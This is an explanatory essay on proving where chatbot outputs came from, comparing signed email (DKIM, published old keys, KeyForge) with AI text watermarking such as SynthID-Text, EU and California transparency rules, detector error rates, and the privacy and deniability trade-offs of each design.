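No large mail provider appears to have published its old keys, though the idea came up on the IETF's DKIM mailing list three months before Green's post. In *DKIM key rotation best practice*, Brandon Long of Google described publishing a key as "a mechanism for plausible deniability". Stephen Farrell, another participant, said he would like to see it "well-defined and used". nicholasjohnson.ch (2023) called on Gmail, Outlook, Yahoo and others to publish their old keys.

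That year diziet released free software that automatically replaces signing keys and publishes the old secret ones, and guessed that most providers did neither. Fastmail was replacing its keys, every two or three weeks by diziet's estimate, but not publishing the old secret keys. Anyone who had saved the public keys, as an archive or a news agency might, could still check old Fastmail messages.

The proposed successor to DKIM would sign more of each message. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), written by employees of Yahoo, Google and Fastmail, would have servers sign nearly all the headers, the delivery addresses used at each step and a timestamp. It was still a draft at the start of November 2026. Unless providers also release old keys, a stolen DKIM2 message would prove more than a stolen message does today.

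### How far the comparison with chats holds

Green's argument applies most directly to a provider that signs every chat by default. Its users wouldn't have asked for proof, and a thief who copied their chats would probably get the signatures too.

In some ways signed chats would be worse for deniability than signed email. Old DKIM keys disappear from DNS and other people have to save them, whereas the March 2026 proposal would deliberately keep every old public key online. Its signed record would also give the time to the second, while the signature on the Pozharskyi email could only narrow its date to a period of nearly five years.

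Chats are also often more intimate than email. People write an email for someone else to read, and they know the recipient may keep it or pass it on. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump, a debt or a failing marriage may not have told anyone else. A reporter can ask the recipient of an unsigned email to confirm it, but often the only other record of a stolen chat is in the provider's logs. A signature would therefore do more to help a thief prove that a chat is real than it does with email.

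On the other hand, an email signature covers the user's own words. A chatbot provider's signature covers the model's words, and the user's only if the provider includes the input, as the March proposal does. A provider could sign only the answers, leaving no direct proof of what the user typed. However, chatbots often repeat the question. If a signed answer begins "Since your biopsy was positive and you haven't told your manager", the user would have little deniability even without a signature on the question.

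Signed chats would also be weaker evidence than signed email of who was typing. Gmail signs a message as coming from a particular account, which an outsider can't normally use without the password. The proposed record for chats doesn't identify the user, so anyone could pretend to be someone else in a chat and get a genuine signature on the reply. The signed time limits this kind of impersonation, because someone who sets out to smear a person today can't get a record dated last year. But a reporter would still need other evidence to tie an old signed chat to a particular person.

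The largest difference is that chatbots have no equivalent of spam. Mail servers accept messages from strangers, often through several other servers, and without DKIM they would have more trouble telling real senders from fake ones, so Green wants the proof to expire rather than asking providers to stop signing. A person using a chatbot normally connects directly to the provider's website, and the browser checks the site's certificate, so signing the outputs wouldn't make that person any safer from impostors. Software agents that reach a model through a router do need a way to check its outputs, but only for a few seconds.

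The direct connection also allows methods that don't work for email. *KeyForge* rejects several kinds of deniable authentication because a mail server may not know a message's final destination, and contacting the recipient's server about every message would be impractical. A chatbot provider knows which account it is answering and is already exchanging data with it.

The comparison with email also leaves out a reason to sign chats. In the Hacker News discussion, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek argues that no rational user would want outsiders to be able to verify their mail, because "they can only lose from it". This is an overstatement even for email, since a user may need to prove that they received a threat. The claim is less true of chatbots, because the words a user most needs to prove are usually the model's. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, for example, the user wants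 lasting proof of that advice, which the provider may not want to exist.

Green's advice to sign deliberately doesn't help here, because only the provider can sign the model's answer. A provider could sign answers on request, as with the download button that the Harvard Library Innovation Lab proposed, so that nobody would get proof they hadn't asked for. But the user would have to request the signature before knowing that the model's advice was wrong.

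## The case for marking only that AI was involved

A third group wants a mark that shows a machine helped to produce a text, but not who asked for it or what they asked. A newspaper could check whether a chatbot had probably written a letter to the editor. But a patient who received dangerous advice couldn't use the mark to prove it, because it wouldn't tie the answer to a question, a time or an account. For the same reason, it would do little to help a thief prove that stolen chats were real.

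The European Union has written this position into law, in Article 50(2) of its AI Act. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues explain how companies can comply in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. They justify marking by the risks of misinformation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception, in which people mistake generated material for something else. The code doesn't commit companies to keeping users' prompts. A company that chooses to log text may log only what its model wrote and must give users control over what it keeps and for how long.

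### How SynthID-Text works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark can replace this draw with one that looks just as random but that someone with a secret key can recompute later. Anthropic traces the idea to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Google DeepMind's version is SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe in detail. For each new word, the software takes four steps:

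1. It hashes the secret key together with the last four tokens. The result is a seed, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same key and the same four tokens.
2. It uses the seed to give every possible next word a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. It does this several times over, to get a separate set of scores for each round of a tournament.
3. It draws a group of candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. A three-round tournament needs eight candidates.
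4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair the word with the higher score wins, and the software breaks ties at random. The winners meet in the next round under new scores, and the last one left becomes the next word.

For each token in a passage, the detector recomputes the seed from the key and the four preceding tokens, then looks up that token's scores. It averages the scores over the whole passage. It doesn't need the model or any record of the conversation. Text written without the key should average about one half, because its author didn't know the scores. Marked text averages higher, and the detector flags a passage whose average exceeds a chosen threshold.

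Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models, gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey". Suppose the model gives the two words equal probability and the tournament has only one round, so the software draws two candidates. The two words' scores have four equally likely combinations. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, the software picks "grey" only when both draws are "grey", which happens a quarter of the time.

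| Score of "overcast" | Score of "grey" | Chance of picking "overcast" | Chance that the chosen word scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Average | | 50% | 62.5% |

Over many sentences the model still picks "overcast" half the time, as it would without a watermark. But the chosen word has a score of 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% for a writer without the key. The detector looks for that difference. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds instead of one, which gives more evidence per word, although each extra round adds less than the one before.

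The law firm ArentFox Schiff argues in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that watermarking will sometimes make a model choose a less precise word. In the example, the watermark sometimes produces "grey" where an ordinary draw would have produced "overcast", but it does the reverse equally often. Only words that the model proposed can enter the tournament. Google tested the method on nearly 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no loss of quality in users' ratings.

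The objection applies better to another setting of SynthID-Text, in which more than two words compete in each match. This makes the mark stronger but reduces the quality of the text. Even the ordinary setting has a small drawback, because it makes the model's responses somewhat less varied.

### Why length and subject matter

A single word can't show that a passage is marked, since an unmarked word scores 1 half the time. A detector that wrongly flags no more than 1% of unmarked passages would catch only about 12% of marked passages containing 25 choices as even as the one between "overcast" and "grey". It would catch about half of those with 100 such choices and more than 99% of those with 400. A fair coin often gives 16 heads in 25 tosses, but it gives 250 heads in 400 fewer than one time in a million.

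The model often has much less choice about the next word. Anthropic's example is "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where only one continuation is correct. If the model gives a word a 99% probability, nearly all the candidates in the tournament are that word, and it wins whatever its score. In the one-round example, the chosen word would then score 1 about 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The detector would need more than 600 times as many such words to be as confident as it is with even choices.

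Facts, mathematics and code carry less watermark signal than an essay or a story because the model has less freedom to choose its words. A wrong term can break a program, for example, so the model can vary little except in places such as comments. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, as do models trained on human feedback. Better models may therefore be harder to watermark.

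Editing weakens the mark quickly. Replacing one word can spoil its own score and the scores of the next four words, whose seeds depend on it. If someone replaces 10% of the words at random, about 59% of positions still have the original word and the original four before it. If they replace 25%, only about 24% do. OpenAI uses its own method, textGrain, which may differ in this respect, but its detection rate on 400-token passages fell similarly, to 17% after someone replaced a quarter of the words with synonyms.

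Translating a passage with another tool replaces every word and so removes the mark. A passage that Claude translates carries Claude's mark, because Claude chose the words.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with others "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) reports that an amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December, which has now passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026).

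The code of practice is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the Act. But about 190 organisations have signed it, including Anthropic and Google, and it explains what the law's general terms mean in practice.

The code requires files to carry both signed metadata and a watermark hidden in the content. The watermark can survive if the metadata is lost. This requirement covers images, audio, video, and text in formats such as PDF or Word. Text without a container, such as a chatbot's reply, can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Companies may leave texts shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words) unmarked, because current methods can't mark them reliably. According to the code, this threshold is expected to fall as methods improve.

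A company must also provide a way to detect its marks. Detection is normally free and open to the public, but a company may restrict its watermark detector for plain text because the results can be misleading. It must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational institutions. The restriction may last only until more reliable detectors exist.

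These rules let machines recognise generated text but don't guarantee that readers will see a label. A separate part of Article 50 requires publishers to tell readers when AI has generated or altered text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Next Web points out that AI-written novels and marketing copy need no label, and neither does an AI-written news article that an editor has approved. Ball calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and objects that most people who encounter marked material can't use the detectors. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule* that Aaronson was "gratified" that the law had passed but similarly "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

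California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026, is narrower. It applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio, but not text. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in what their systems generate, with the provider's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free public detection tool, which may report data about the system that made a file but not personal data found in the file. Like the European rules, the law requires providers to disclose that AI was involved but not who used it, although the time and identifier reveal more than a text watermark does.

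### What the companies mark

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all watermark text, but not in the same places.

| Company | Method | Chat products | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Worldwide | Worldwide |
| OpenAI | textGrain | EU only | Off unless the customer turns it on |
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini, since 2024 | Yes, according to a reply on its developer forum |

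Anthropic applies the mark to all supported models, including those that customers reach through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It says it does this globally because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit the mark to one region. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, users see no label and can't turn the mark off. Anthropic has also added the mark to older models, but some of them may not carry it reliably if a developer changes the settings for how randomly the model picks words. The company says that even someone with the key couldn't recover anything about the user from the mark.

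OpenAI had working prototypes of a text watermark long before it used one. The blogger Willison (2024) describes a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, in which people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. The company instead prioritized marking audio and images, according to its update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that OpenAI had held back its text tool because people could get around it.

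In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and from Codex, its coding agent, for users in the EU. It did not make this the default everywhere because it wanted to learn from a regional launch first. API customers in any country can turn the watermark on for certain models. Rijo reports that the detector returns only whether it found an OpenAI watermark, without identifying the user or revealing prompts. OpenAI says the textGrain watermarking method matched or beat the others it tested, including SynthID-Text, but it gave no figures for the comparison.

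Google has marked text from Gemini since 2024, and Massin (2026) announced in July, in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, that the company would sign the code. It was harder to find out whether Google also marks text that developers request through its API. Someone who runs a small game in the EU, with scenes that come from Gemini, asked about this on Google's developer forum in *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* European guidelines let a developer rely on the model provider's mark, but Google's public overview mentioned text marking only for the Gemini app and website.

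Someone first replied on a forum that API text carried no mark, then checked "with the team" and said that text from the API and from AI Studio, a Google tool for developers, does carry SynthID. The correction is probably right, but a forum reply is weak evidence for something that decides whether other companies are obeying the law.

### How much a positive result proves

In OpenAI's tests, a detector set to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages caught about 80% of marked 200-token passages about psychology. The chance that a flagged passage carries the mark also depends on how common marked text is among the passages people test, so a 1% false-positive rate does not mean that chance is 99%.

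Suppose a newspaper tests 10,000 letters of that length, and 1 in 100 carries the mark. The detector catches 80 of the 100 marked letters. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900, which is 99 letters. Only 80 of the 179 flagged letters, about 45%, carry the mark.

| Share of 10,000 texts that carry the mark | Marked texts caught | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged | Chance that a positive result is right |
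|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 1 in 10 | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 1 in 2 | 4,000 | 50 | 99% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. A teacher who already has good reason to suspect an essay is closer to the bottom of the table, while an editor who tests everything that arrives may be near the top. Editing the text makes a positive result less reliable. If a quarter of the words in every marked text had changed, and the detector caught 17% of those texts at the same false-positive rate, a positive result would be right about 65% of the time when 1 text in 10 carried the mark, and about 15% of the time when 1 in 100 did.

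Longer passages are of limited help at this setting. At 400 tokens, OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of marked texts, but if only 1 text in 100 carried the mark, a positive result would still be right just under half the time, because nearly all the errors come from unmarked texts. A longer text is more useful for setting a stricter threshold. In the earlier example with 400 even choices, a detector that wrongly flagged only 1 passage in 10,000 would still catch about 90% of marked ones, and with 1 marked text in 100, a positive result would be right about 99% of the time.

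A detector should report how unlikely its result would be by chance, not just whether the passage passed a threshold. The error rates of the company that runs the detector matter too, and Anthropic had published none as of an August article in The Next Web. OpenAI has warned that strong performance under ideal conditions "does not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use".

Even with these errors, a watermark has an advantage over software that looks for phrases and habits common in AI writing. Such software may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often than others, according to Dathathri and colleagues. A watermark detector should not have this bias, because its secret key produces scores unrelated to a person's style. Its false positives should fall at random, unless the person has copied marked text.

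Errors also matter less when nobody is accusing an individual. AI companies want to keep their models' output out of the data they use to train later models, and losing an occasional human-written page to a false positive does them almost no harm. A school that tests 20,000 unmarked essays, however, should expect about 200 false positives, each implicating a particular student.

### What the mark costs in deniability

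A watermark reveals very little about a particular exchange. A reporter who gets a positive result on a stolen chat still doesn't know who generated the text or when, so the user can deny the conversation. Detection needs only the key and the passage, so the provider doesn't have to store conversations, as it would if it identified text by searching its logs.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected to Claude's watermark, citing "your right to private thoughts free of a digital trail". That worry applies better to chat logs than to the watermark, which doesn't link a text to a person. Someone may still run a detector on model-written text that people publish, but not on chats they keep private.

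Users lose the ability to deny using AI. A student, a job applicant or a politician who publishes a long passage from Claude without changing it can no longer safely claim to have written every word. A mark also identifies the company, since each provider has its own key. If colleagues know that only one employee in an office uses Claude, a marked anonymous memo could point to that employee, even though the mark contains nothing about who the user was.

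The code is meant to make this loss last. A company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one recognises older marked text, and a company that closes without a replacement must hand its detector to the authorities. A passage from 2026 could therefore still test positive in 2036 if nobody has changed it. Matthew Green objected to permanent proof in email, where the signature covered a private message. His argument is weaker here because a permanent watermark reveals much less, but his complaint that the sender never asked for the proof applies equally to a user who can't turn the mark off.

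The code also makes a detector's result easier to share. It requires that anyone who uses a detector can download a signed report containing at least a hash of the tested text, an identifier for the detector and the time. A newspaper could show this report to readers who have no access to the detector. The report would prove that the detector returned that result for that text, but the result would still be a probability. To protect people who submit texts, the code requires companies to delete the texts immediately after checking them.

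Watermark detection does little to help someone wrongly suspected of using AI. If Anthropic's detector finds no mark, the text may still have come from another company's model, a model without a watermark, or Claude, with heavy editing afterwards, so a negative result supports a denial much less than a positive result supports an accusation. People can also imitate a company's mark, which gives an accused person another defense but makes every positive result harder to interpret.

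Signed files carry more information than marked plain text. The code encourages companies to include the names of the system and provider and the time of generation in a file's signed metadata, and to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks to add it. The SynthID-Text watermark in plain text does not include a date.

### One mark for every use of AI

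The main complaint about this position is that a single mark covers very different uses of AI. In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick objects that the mark shows only whether someone used AI at all. Masnick uses AI to review and edit articles but not to write them, and expects people hostile to any AI use to treat a positive result as proof of cheating. Masnick thinks that the EU was worried about faked recordings of real people, which have turned out to be a smaller problem than it feared, and that the mark will mostly harm people who use AI properly.

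The Next Web notes that the AI Act doesn't require marking when a system only helps with standard editing, and that the Commission gives grammar correction as an example. Anthropic applies its mark at the level of the model, so the mark doesn't distinguish between an article the model wrote and one it corrected.

Anthropic replies that the mark attaches only to words Claude chooses. A text that Claude has lightly proofread consists almost entirely of the person's own words, so the mark may be too weak to detect. The way SynthID-Text works supports this. When a model copies a sentence and corrects a comma, it is nearly certain of every next word, so the tournament has almost no effect on which word is chosen. If Claude freely chose 20 words in an essay of 1,000, the average score in the one-round example would rise from 0.5 to 0.5025, below the score of about 0.537 needed to flag the essay.

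The reply is convincing for grammar and spelling but doesn't cover translation. Someone who writes an article in Portuguese and asks Claude for an English version has supplied every idea and fact, but Claude chose every English word, so the whole text carries the mark. Summarizing a person's own notes or rewriting their paragraph more clearly causes the same problem to varying degrees. People writing in a second language are among those most likely to need this help, and style-based detectors may already flag their work too often.

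A person who wants to deceive can ask a model that adds no watermark to rewrite the text. Many such models are available to download, and their users can switch off any marking the developer included. The mark therefore catches careless deceivers, along with honest users who saw no reason to hide anything. There may be many careless deceivers, since most people who post fake reviews or hand in a chatbot's essay want to save effort, but nobody has measured how many of them a watermark would catch.

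The code allows some finer distinctions. It encourages companies to record in a file's metadata what kind of change the AI made, such as removing an object from a photograph, and it lets detectors report how much of a text came from the model and where. Reporting that only the third paragraph carries the mark would be fairer to someone who asked for help with one paragraph, though a single paragraph is often too short to test reliably. No such report could distinguish the Portuguese author from someone who had Claude invent an article in English, because Claude chose all the words in both cases. A reader who wants to know which happened has to ask the author, who could show the Portuguese draft.

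## Designs that prove origin for a limited time or to a limited audience

The fourth position is a compromise. Its supporters want providers to prove where an output came from, but only for a short time or only to chosen people. They rely on honest users needing more limited proof than thieves do. A software agent that receives a reply through a router needs proof for a few seconds. A customer who wants to complain about one answer may need proof for years, but only of that answer. Someone who steals a laptop wants proof of every chat on it, and wants that proof to convince strangers months later. A good design would give the agent and the customer the proof they need, while leaving the thief with chats no more convincing than unsigned text.

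### Publishing old signing keys

Matthew Green's proposal to keep replacing signing keys and publish the old secret keys needs few changes to work for chats. Once a key is public, anyone can invent an exchange, date it to the period when the key was in use, and add a valid signature.

Suppose a provider uses a new key each month and publishes each secret key one month after retiring it.

| Date | Event | Value of the signature on the January chat |
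|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2027 | The user asks about a diagnosis, and the provider signs the exchange | Convinces anyone |
| 1 February | The provider switches to a new key and keeps the January key secret | Convinces anyone |
| 10 February | One thief copies the laptop | Convinces anyone, for another 19 days |
| 1 March | The provider publishes the January secret key | None from now on |
| 10 April | Another thief copies the laptop | None |

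Someone who steals the files in February has to get the signature checked before the provider publishes its signing key on 1 March. A reporter who checks it on 20 February can be sure that it came from the provider's key, and can stay sure after the key is published. Readers who check it in March can't rule out forgery, so they have to take the reporter's word for it. Someone who steals the same files in April gets the same valid signature, but by then anyone could have made one like it using the key on the provider's website.

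By 10 February the provider has published every key up to December's, so a thief who steals a year of chats that day can prove the origin of only the last 41 days' worth. Publishing the keys doesn't affect software agents, because they check each signature on arrival.

The software that diziet wrote for mail servers publishes its secret signing keys, so messages stay provable for only a few days after sending. It can run without much attention. An early version ran for a year, and its author had forgotten about it. The software adds a line to each message, headed "NOTE REGARDING DKIM KEY COMPROMISE", with the web address where the secret key will appear. A chat provider could put a similar notice in its signed records for people who wouldn't think to ask whether the key is public.

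The user still depends on the provider to publish its old private signing key. If the company goes bankrupt in February, or an employee forgets, the January signatures stay convincing.

### Signatures that anyone can forge after a few minutes

A shorter delay protects users better, so a provider might want to replace its key every 15 minutes. *KeyForge* rejects this for email because administrators often change DNS entries by hand, other servers keep outdated copies of them, and a company would have to store and guard many keys. A chat provider could avoid DNS by publishing keys on its own website, but everyone who checks its signatures would still need 96 new public keys a day.

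The paper's solution is a forward-forgeable signature, which keeps one public key for years while the secret keys expire gradually. Each signature carries a tag for a 15-minute period. The signer can release "expiry information" for past tags, which lets anyone forge signatures with those tags but not with later ones. The definition also requires that nobody can tell a forged signature from a real one, even with the expiry information.

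KeyForge, the main design in the paper, arranges its secret keys as a tree, with a master key at the top and keys for years, months, days and quarter-hours below it. Anyone who has a key can derive the keys beneath it, but not those above it. If the tree started in January 2026, then by 12:05 on 14 May 2027 the server would have published one key for 2026, four for January to April, 13 for the first days of May and 48 for that morning. Those 66 keys are enough to forge a signature for any of the 47,856 quarter-hours that have passed.

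A message signed at 10:03 gets the tag for the quarter-hour that contains 10:18, which allows 15 minutes for slow mail. That period ends at 10:30, and the server waits until 10:35 to publish its key because clocks may disagree by a few minutes. Every signature becomes forgeable 20 to 35 minutes after signing. In the stolen Podesta emails, 47,349 of 48,246 messages, about 98%, arrived in under 12 minutes. A chatbot's reply goes straight to the user, so a provider could probably choose a shorter period.

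The researchers built two versions of KeyForge. KeyForgeB derives its keys with specialised mathematics, and KeyForgeC uses a chain of ordinary certificates. The researchers measured both on a single core of a 2017 laptop, alongside their TimeForge design and two standard signature methods.

| Method | Signature size | Signatures made per second | Signatures checked per second |
|---|---|---|---|
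| RSA-2048, the usual choice for DKIM | 256 bytes | 1,075 | 19,966 |
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 27,001 | 9,781 |
| KeyForgeB | 98 bytes | 2,932 | 298 |
| KeyForgeC | 160 bytes | 17,197 | 7,541 |
| TimeForge | 841 bytes | 50 | 43 |

Neither computation time nor data size is a serious obstacle for KeyForge. Its figures apply when the receiver has already fetched the month's key data, which is two or three kilobytes. KeyForgeC takes about 0.13 milliseconds to check a signature, while reading an average Podesta email from disk and hashing it took about 10 milliseconds. The published expiry information averages 4 kilobytes over two years with a four-level tree of equal branches, compared with 4.5 megabytes without a tree.

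TimeForge doesn't require the signer to publish anything. It relies on a public timekeeper that issues signed statements of the current time. Instead of an ordinary signature, the sender attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Here it shows that whoever made the proof had either the sender's signature on this message or a time statement from at least 15 minutes after it. Until then no such time statement exists, so the proof must have come from the sender. Later anyone can get one and make an equally good proof for an invented message. Users depend on the timekeeper instead of on the provider keeping a promise. The researchers present TimeForge as a proof of concept because it is slow.

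With either design, a thief who copies the laptop once can prove the origin of only the last half-hour or so of chats. Spyware that stays on the laptop is harder to defend against, because it can send each signed record to a reporter within seconds. *KeyForge* argues that no one-way message can prevent this, since a message that convinces its receiver will also convince anyone who sees it next.

The paper's answer is "forge-on-request", which lets anyone with an account ask the server to sign a text they made up, addressed only to themselves. Users know which messages they invented, but outsiders don't, so even a fresh signature can't prove a message's origin to a reporter. For email, this requires extra traffic between mail servers. A chat provider is already connected to the user and could offer it with little overhead, as long as the signature names the account so that nobody else's software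 accepts it. However, the company would have to put a valid signature on any dangerous advice a user made up, and few companies are likely to agree to that.

KeyForge also allows different expiry times for different messages, so a contract's origin could stay provable for years and a private message's for minutes. A chatbot could offer this as a setting. However, the expiry time would be visible in the record, so a user who chose the shortest one for a single conversation would draw a thief's attention to it.

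### Proof that convinces one recipient

A provider can also limit who is convinced. The simplest way is to attach a message authentication code to each reply, computed with a key that the provider shares with one customer. The customer's agent can then check that a router hasn't altered the reply. The codes wouldn't convince a reporter, even if a thief handed over the key with them, because anyone with the key could have produced the codes. The encrypted connection between a browser and a website protects data in a similar way. Researchers have found ways to extract proof of origin from such connections, but a page that the user saves doesn't prove where it came from.

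A designated-verifier signature does the same job with public keys. The customer gives the provider a public key, and the provider makes a signature showing that either the provider or the holder of the customer's secret key produced the text. The customer knows they didn't produce it, so it must have come from the provider, but outsiders can't tell which of the two did. Unlike a mail server's operator, a chat provider always knows whose key to use.

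The deniability is weaker if the thief has the chats but not the customer's secret key, which many phones and laptops keep in a chip that never releases it. The reporter can then rule out the thief as the author, leaving the provider and the customer, and few customers would forge chats about their own illness. Variants that can be checked only with the customer's key avoid this problem. But *KeyForge* notes that deniability could still fail if secure hardware recorded every use of the key, because the record would show that the customer had never used it to forge anything.

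These methods protect well against dishonest routers but don't help in a dispute. If a customer shows a court the authentication code for an output that gave a dangerous dose, the court can conclude only that the provider or the customer made the code.

Some providers attach check values to their models' reasoning that have an even narrower audience, because only the provider can use them. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page in its current API documentation, describes a "signature" field on each block of reasoning. The field is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software sends back unchanged with the next request so that Anthropic's server can decrypt it. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, which covers the same models on Amazon's cloud, states that the field is also used to verify that Claude generated the block. In Anthropic's sample response, the answer itself has no such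 field.

Green tested these fields in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). The string in each field grows when the model thinks harder, and changing any of it produces an error when the customer sends it back. Green concluded that the string is encrypted data with a built-in check against tampering and, despite the field's name, appears to contain no signature. Customers therefore cannot check the fields themselves. OpenAI's reasoning blocks look similar. In January 2026 Anthropic's servers began rejecting some of the fields as invalid. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) gave a temporary remedy, which was to avoid moving conversations between Anthropic's own service and the Amazon and Google versions.

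A private check can still help a thief if the provider runs it for anyone who asks. A reporter could paste a stolen reasoning block into their own request and see whether the API accepts it. Anthropic has made this harder on four recent models, where, according to its *Preserved thinking*, a block can be read only in requests from the account that created it or a linked account. The API drops blocks from other accounts without an error, and the company gives protecting leaked transcripts as one reason. This prevents the reporter's test only if the API also silently drops altered blocks. If it returned an error for them, the reporter could still tell them from genuine ones.

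A thief who has taken over the account could also get evidence that the user's questions are genuine, as well as the model's reasoning. On some models, the API now returns an error unless a reasoning block is sent back with the same earlier messages that produced it. Acceptance wouldn't show who typed the questions or when, since the thief could have held the whole conversation in that account the same morning.

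### A certificate when the user asks

A provider could sign a chat only when the user requests it, as with the download button proposed by the Harvard Library Innovation Lab. A thief who copies the files on the user's laptop would then have proof of origin only for the chats the user chose to certify.

The EU came close to recommending signed certificates for AI-generated text. In March, *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) encouraged providers to let users download a signed "provenance certificate" for free text, which would contain a certified copy of the output and link it to the specific AI system. The draft did not mention the user's question, so the certificate could have revealed less than a full signed record.

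The human rights organisation WITNESS kept the certificate in its suggested revisions but proposed that signed metadata contain no personally identifiable information by default, unless it was strictly necessary or the user had chosen to include it. It argued that the EU's general privacy law was not enough, because people disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata.

The final code dropped the certificate. It came out on 10 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). For free-form text, Bontcheva and colleagues ask only for a watermark. They kept a signed download for the report on a detector's result, but that report doesn't certify that a model wrote the text. The final code includes exceptions much like the ones WITNESS wanted.

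The code does not stop providers from offering certificates, and they may offer something similar by accident. Because the code requires signed metadata in files, a user who exports an answer as a PDF should get a signed copy. That copy proves less than a certificate designed as evidence, since the metadata need only state that AI generated or altered the content. But a thief who finds the exported file gets the same proof as the user.

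A thief who has the user's password is more dangerous than one who has the laptop, because the password lets the thief request certificates for the user's whole history. The provider could accept requests only in the first few days after a chat, but people often discover much later that advice was wrong. Asking for the password again would not help, because the thief has it. A better safeguard might be to notify the user and wait a week before issuing the certificate. Honest users would only have to wait, and the victim of a theft would have a chance to object, unless the thief also controls the email address that receives the notice.

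To certify an old chat on request, the provider must also have kept the chat, or at least a hash of it. A provider that deletes everything after 30 days can't certify a conversation from last year, but keeping everything creates a store of chats that others can steal or demand.

### Lookups and shared links

Chatbot users can already share a conversation through a link to a page on the provider's website. Because the page is at the provider's own address, it is good evidence that the conversation is real. When the user deletes the link, the page disappears, and a copy that someone saved is little better than a screenshot. A date-stamped copy in an independent web archive is stronger evidence because the archive has no stake in the matter, so deletion doesn't always remove the proof.

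A thief who steals a laptop gets no such page unless the user had already shared the chat. A thief with the password can create one, but the user can delete it after noticing, which they couldn't do with a signed certificate. A customer with a complaint can create the link a year later if the chat still exists. However, the company they are complaining about holds the evidence and could remove or change the page, so a customer who expects a lawsuit would do better with a signature.

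In a lookup system, a reader starts with a text and searches for its source. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* describes an ambitious version. AI companies would give every conversation with a free model its own web address and date, and search engines would index them. A reader who highlighted a suspicious claim could see whether it matched a chatbot's output word for word. The memo estimates that ChatGPT would add billions of conversations a year, a volume it describes as manageable for search engines.

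This would be worse for deniability than the Harvard lab's public database of hashes, because a reporter would need only one distinctive sentence from a stolen chat to find the original. The pages would contain only the model's answers, with personal information removed, but according to the memo, someone might still work out who the user was by reading the answers together. The memo suggests removing the names of neighbourhoods but not states, and showing the answers in random order. Users could also ask for a page to be taken down, as they can with search results.

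Those measures protect anonymity, so they matter less when the thief already knows whose laptop it was. Asking users first would help, but the memo warns that letting them opt in or out could make the lookup much less reliable. To expose deceptive text, the scheme needs nearly every conversation, including those of people who would refuse.

A private lookup would be safer. The provider could keep its records to itself and confirm a passage's origin only after the account holder agrees. The EU code doesn't require this, although it already gives users control over logging.

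### Keeping the proof with a timestamp

Some of Green's critics pointed out a loophole in signatures that expire. A thief who has a signed record before the key becomes public can preserve the proof of origin by showing that the record existed before then.

In the earlier example, the thief copies the laptop on 10 February. The next day the thief hashes the signed record and posts the hash to a public blockchain, a shared ledger whose dated entries nobody can practically change. The provider publishes the January key on 1 March. In April the thief shows a reporter the record and the ledger entry. The signature existed on 11 February, when only the provider could have made it, so the chat is as provable as if the key were still secret. The thief can cheaply and easily do this for the whole laptop by hashing a list of all the records' hashes and posting that single value, which reveals nothing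 to anyone who doesn't have the files.

Green replied in 2020 that the trick is clever but involves a stronger attacker than the one people mostly face. He argued that the main harm comes from signatures that stay in a mailbox for years, where a thief can steal them in a single break-in. Publishing old keys fixes that problem immediately, and a defense against an attacker who is present while the mail arrives can come later.

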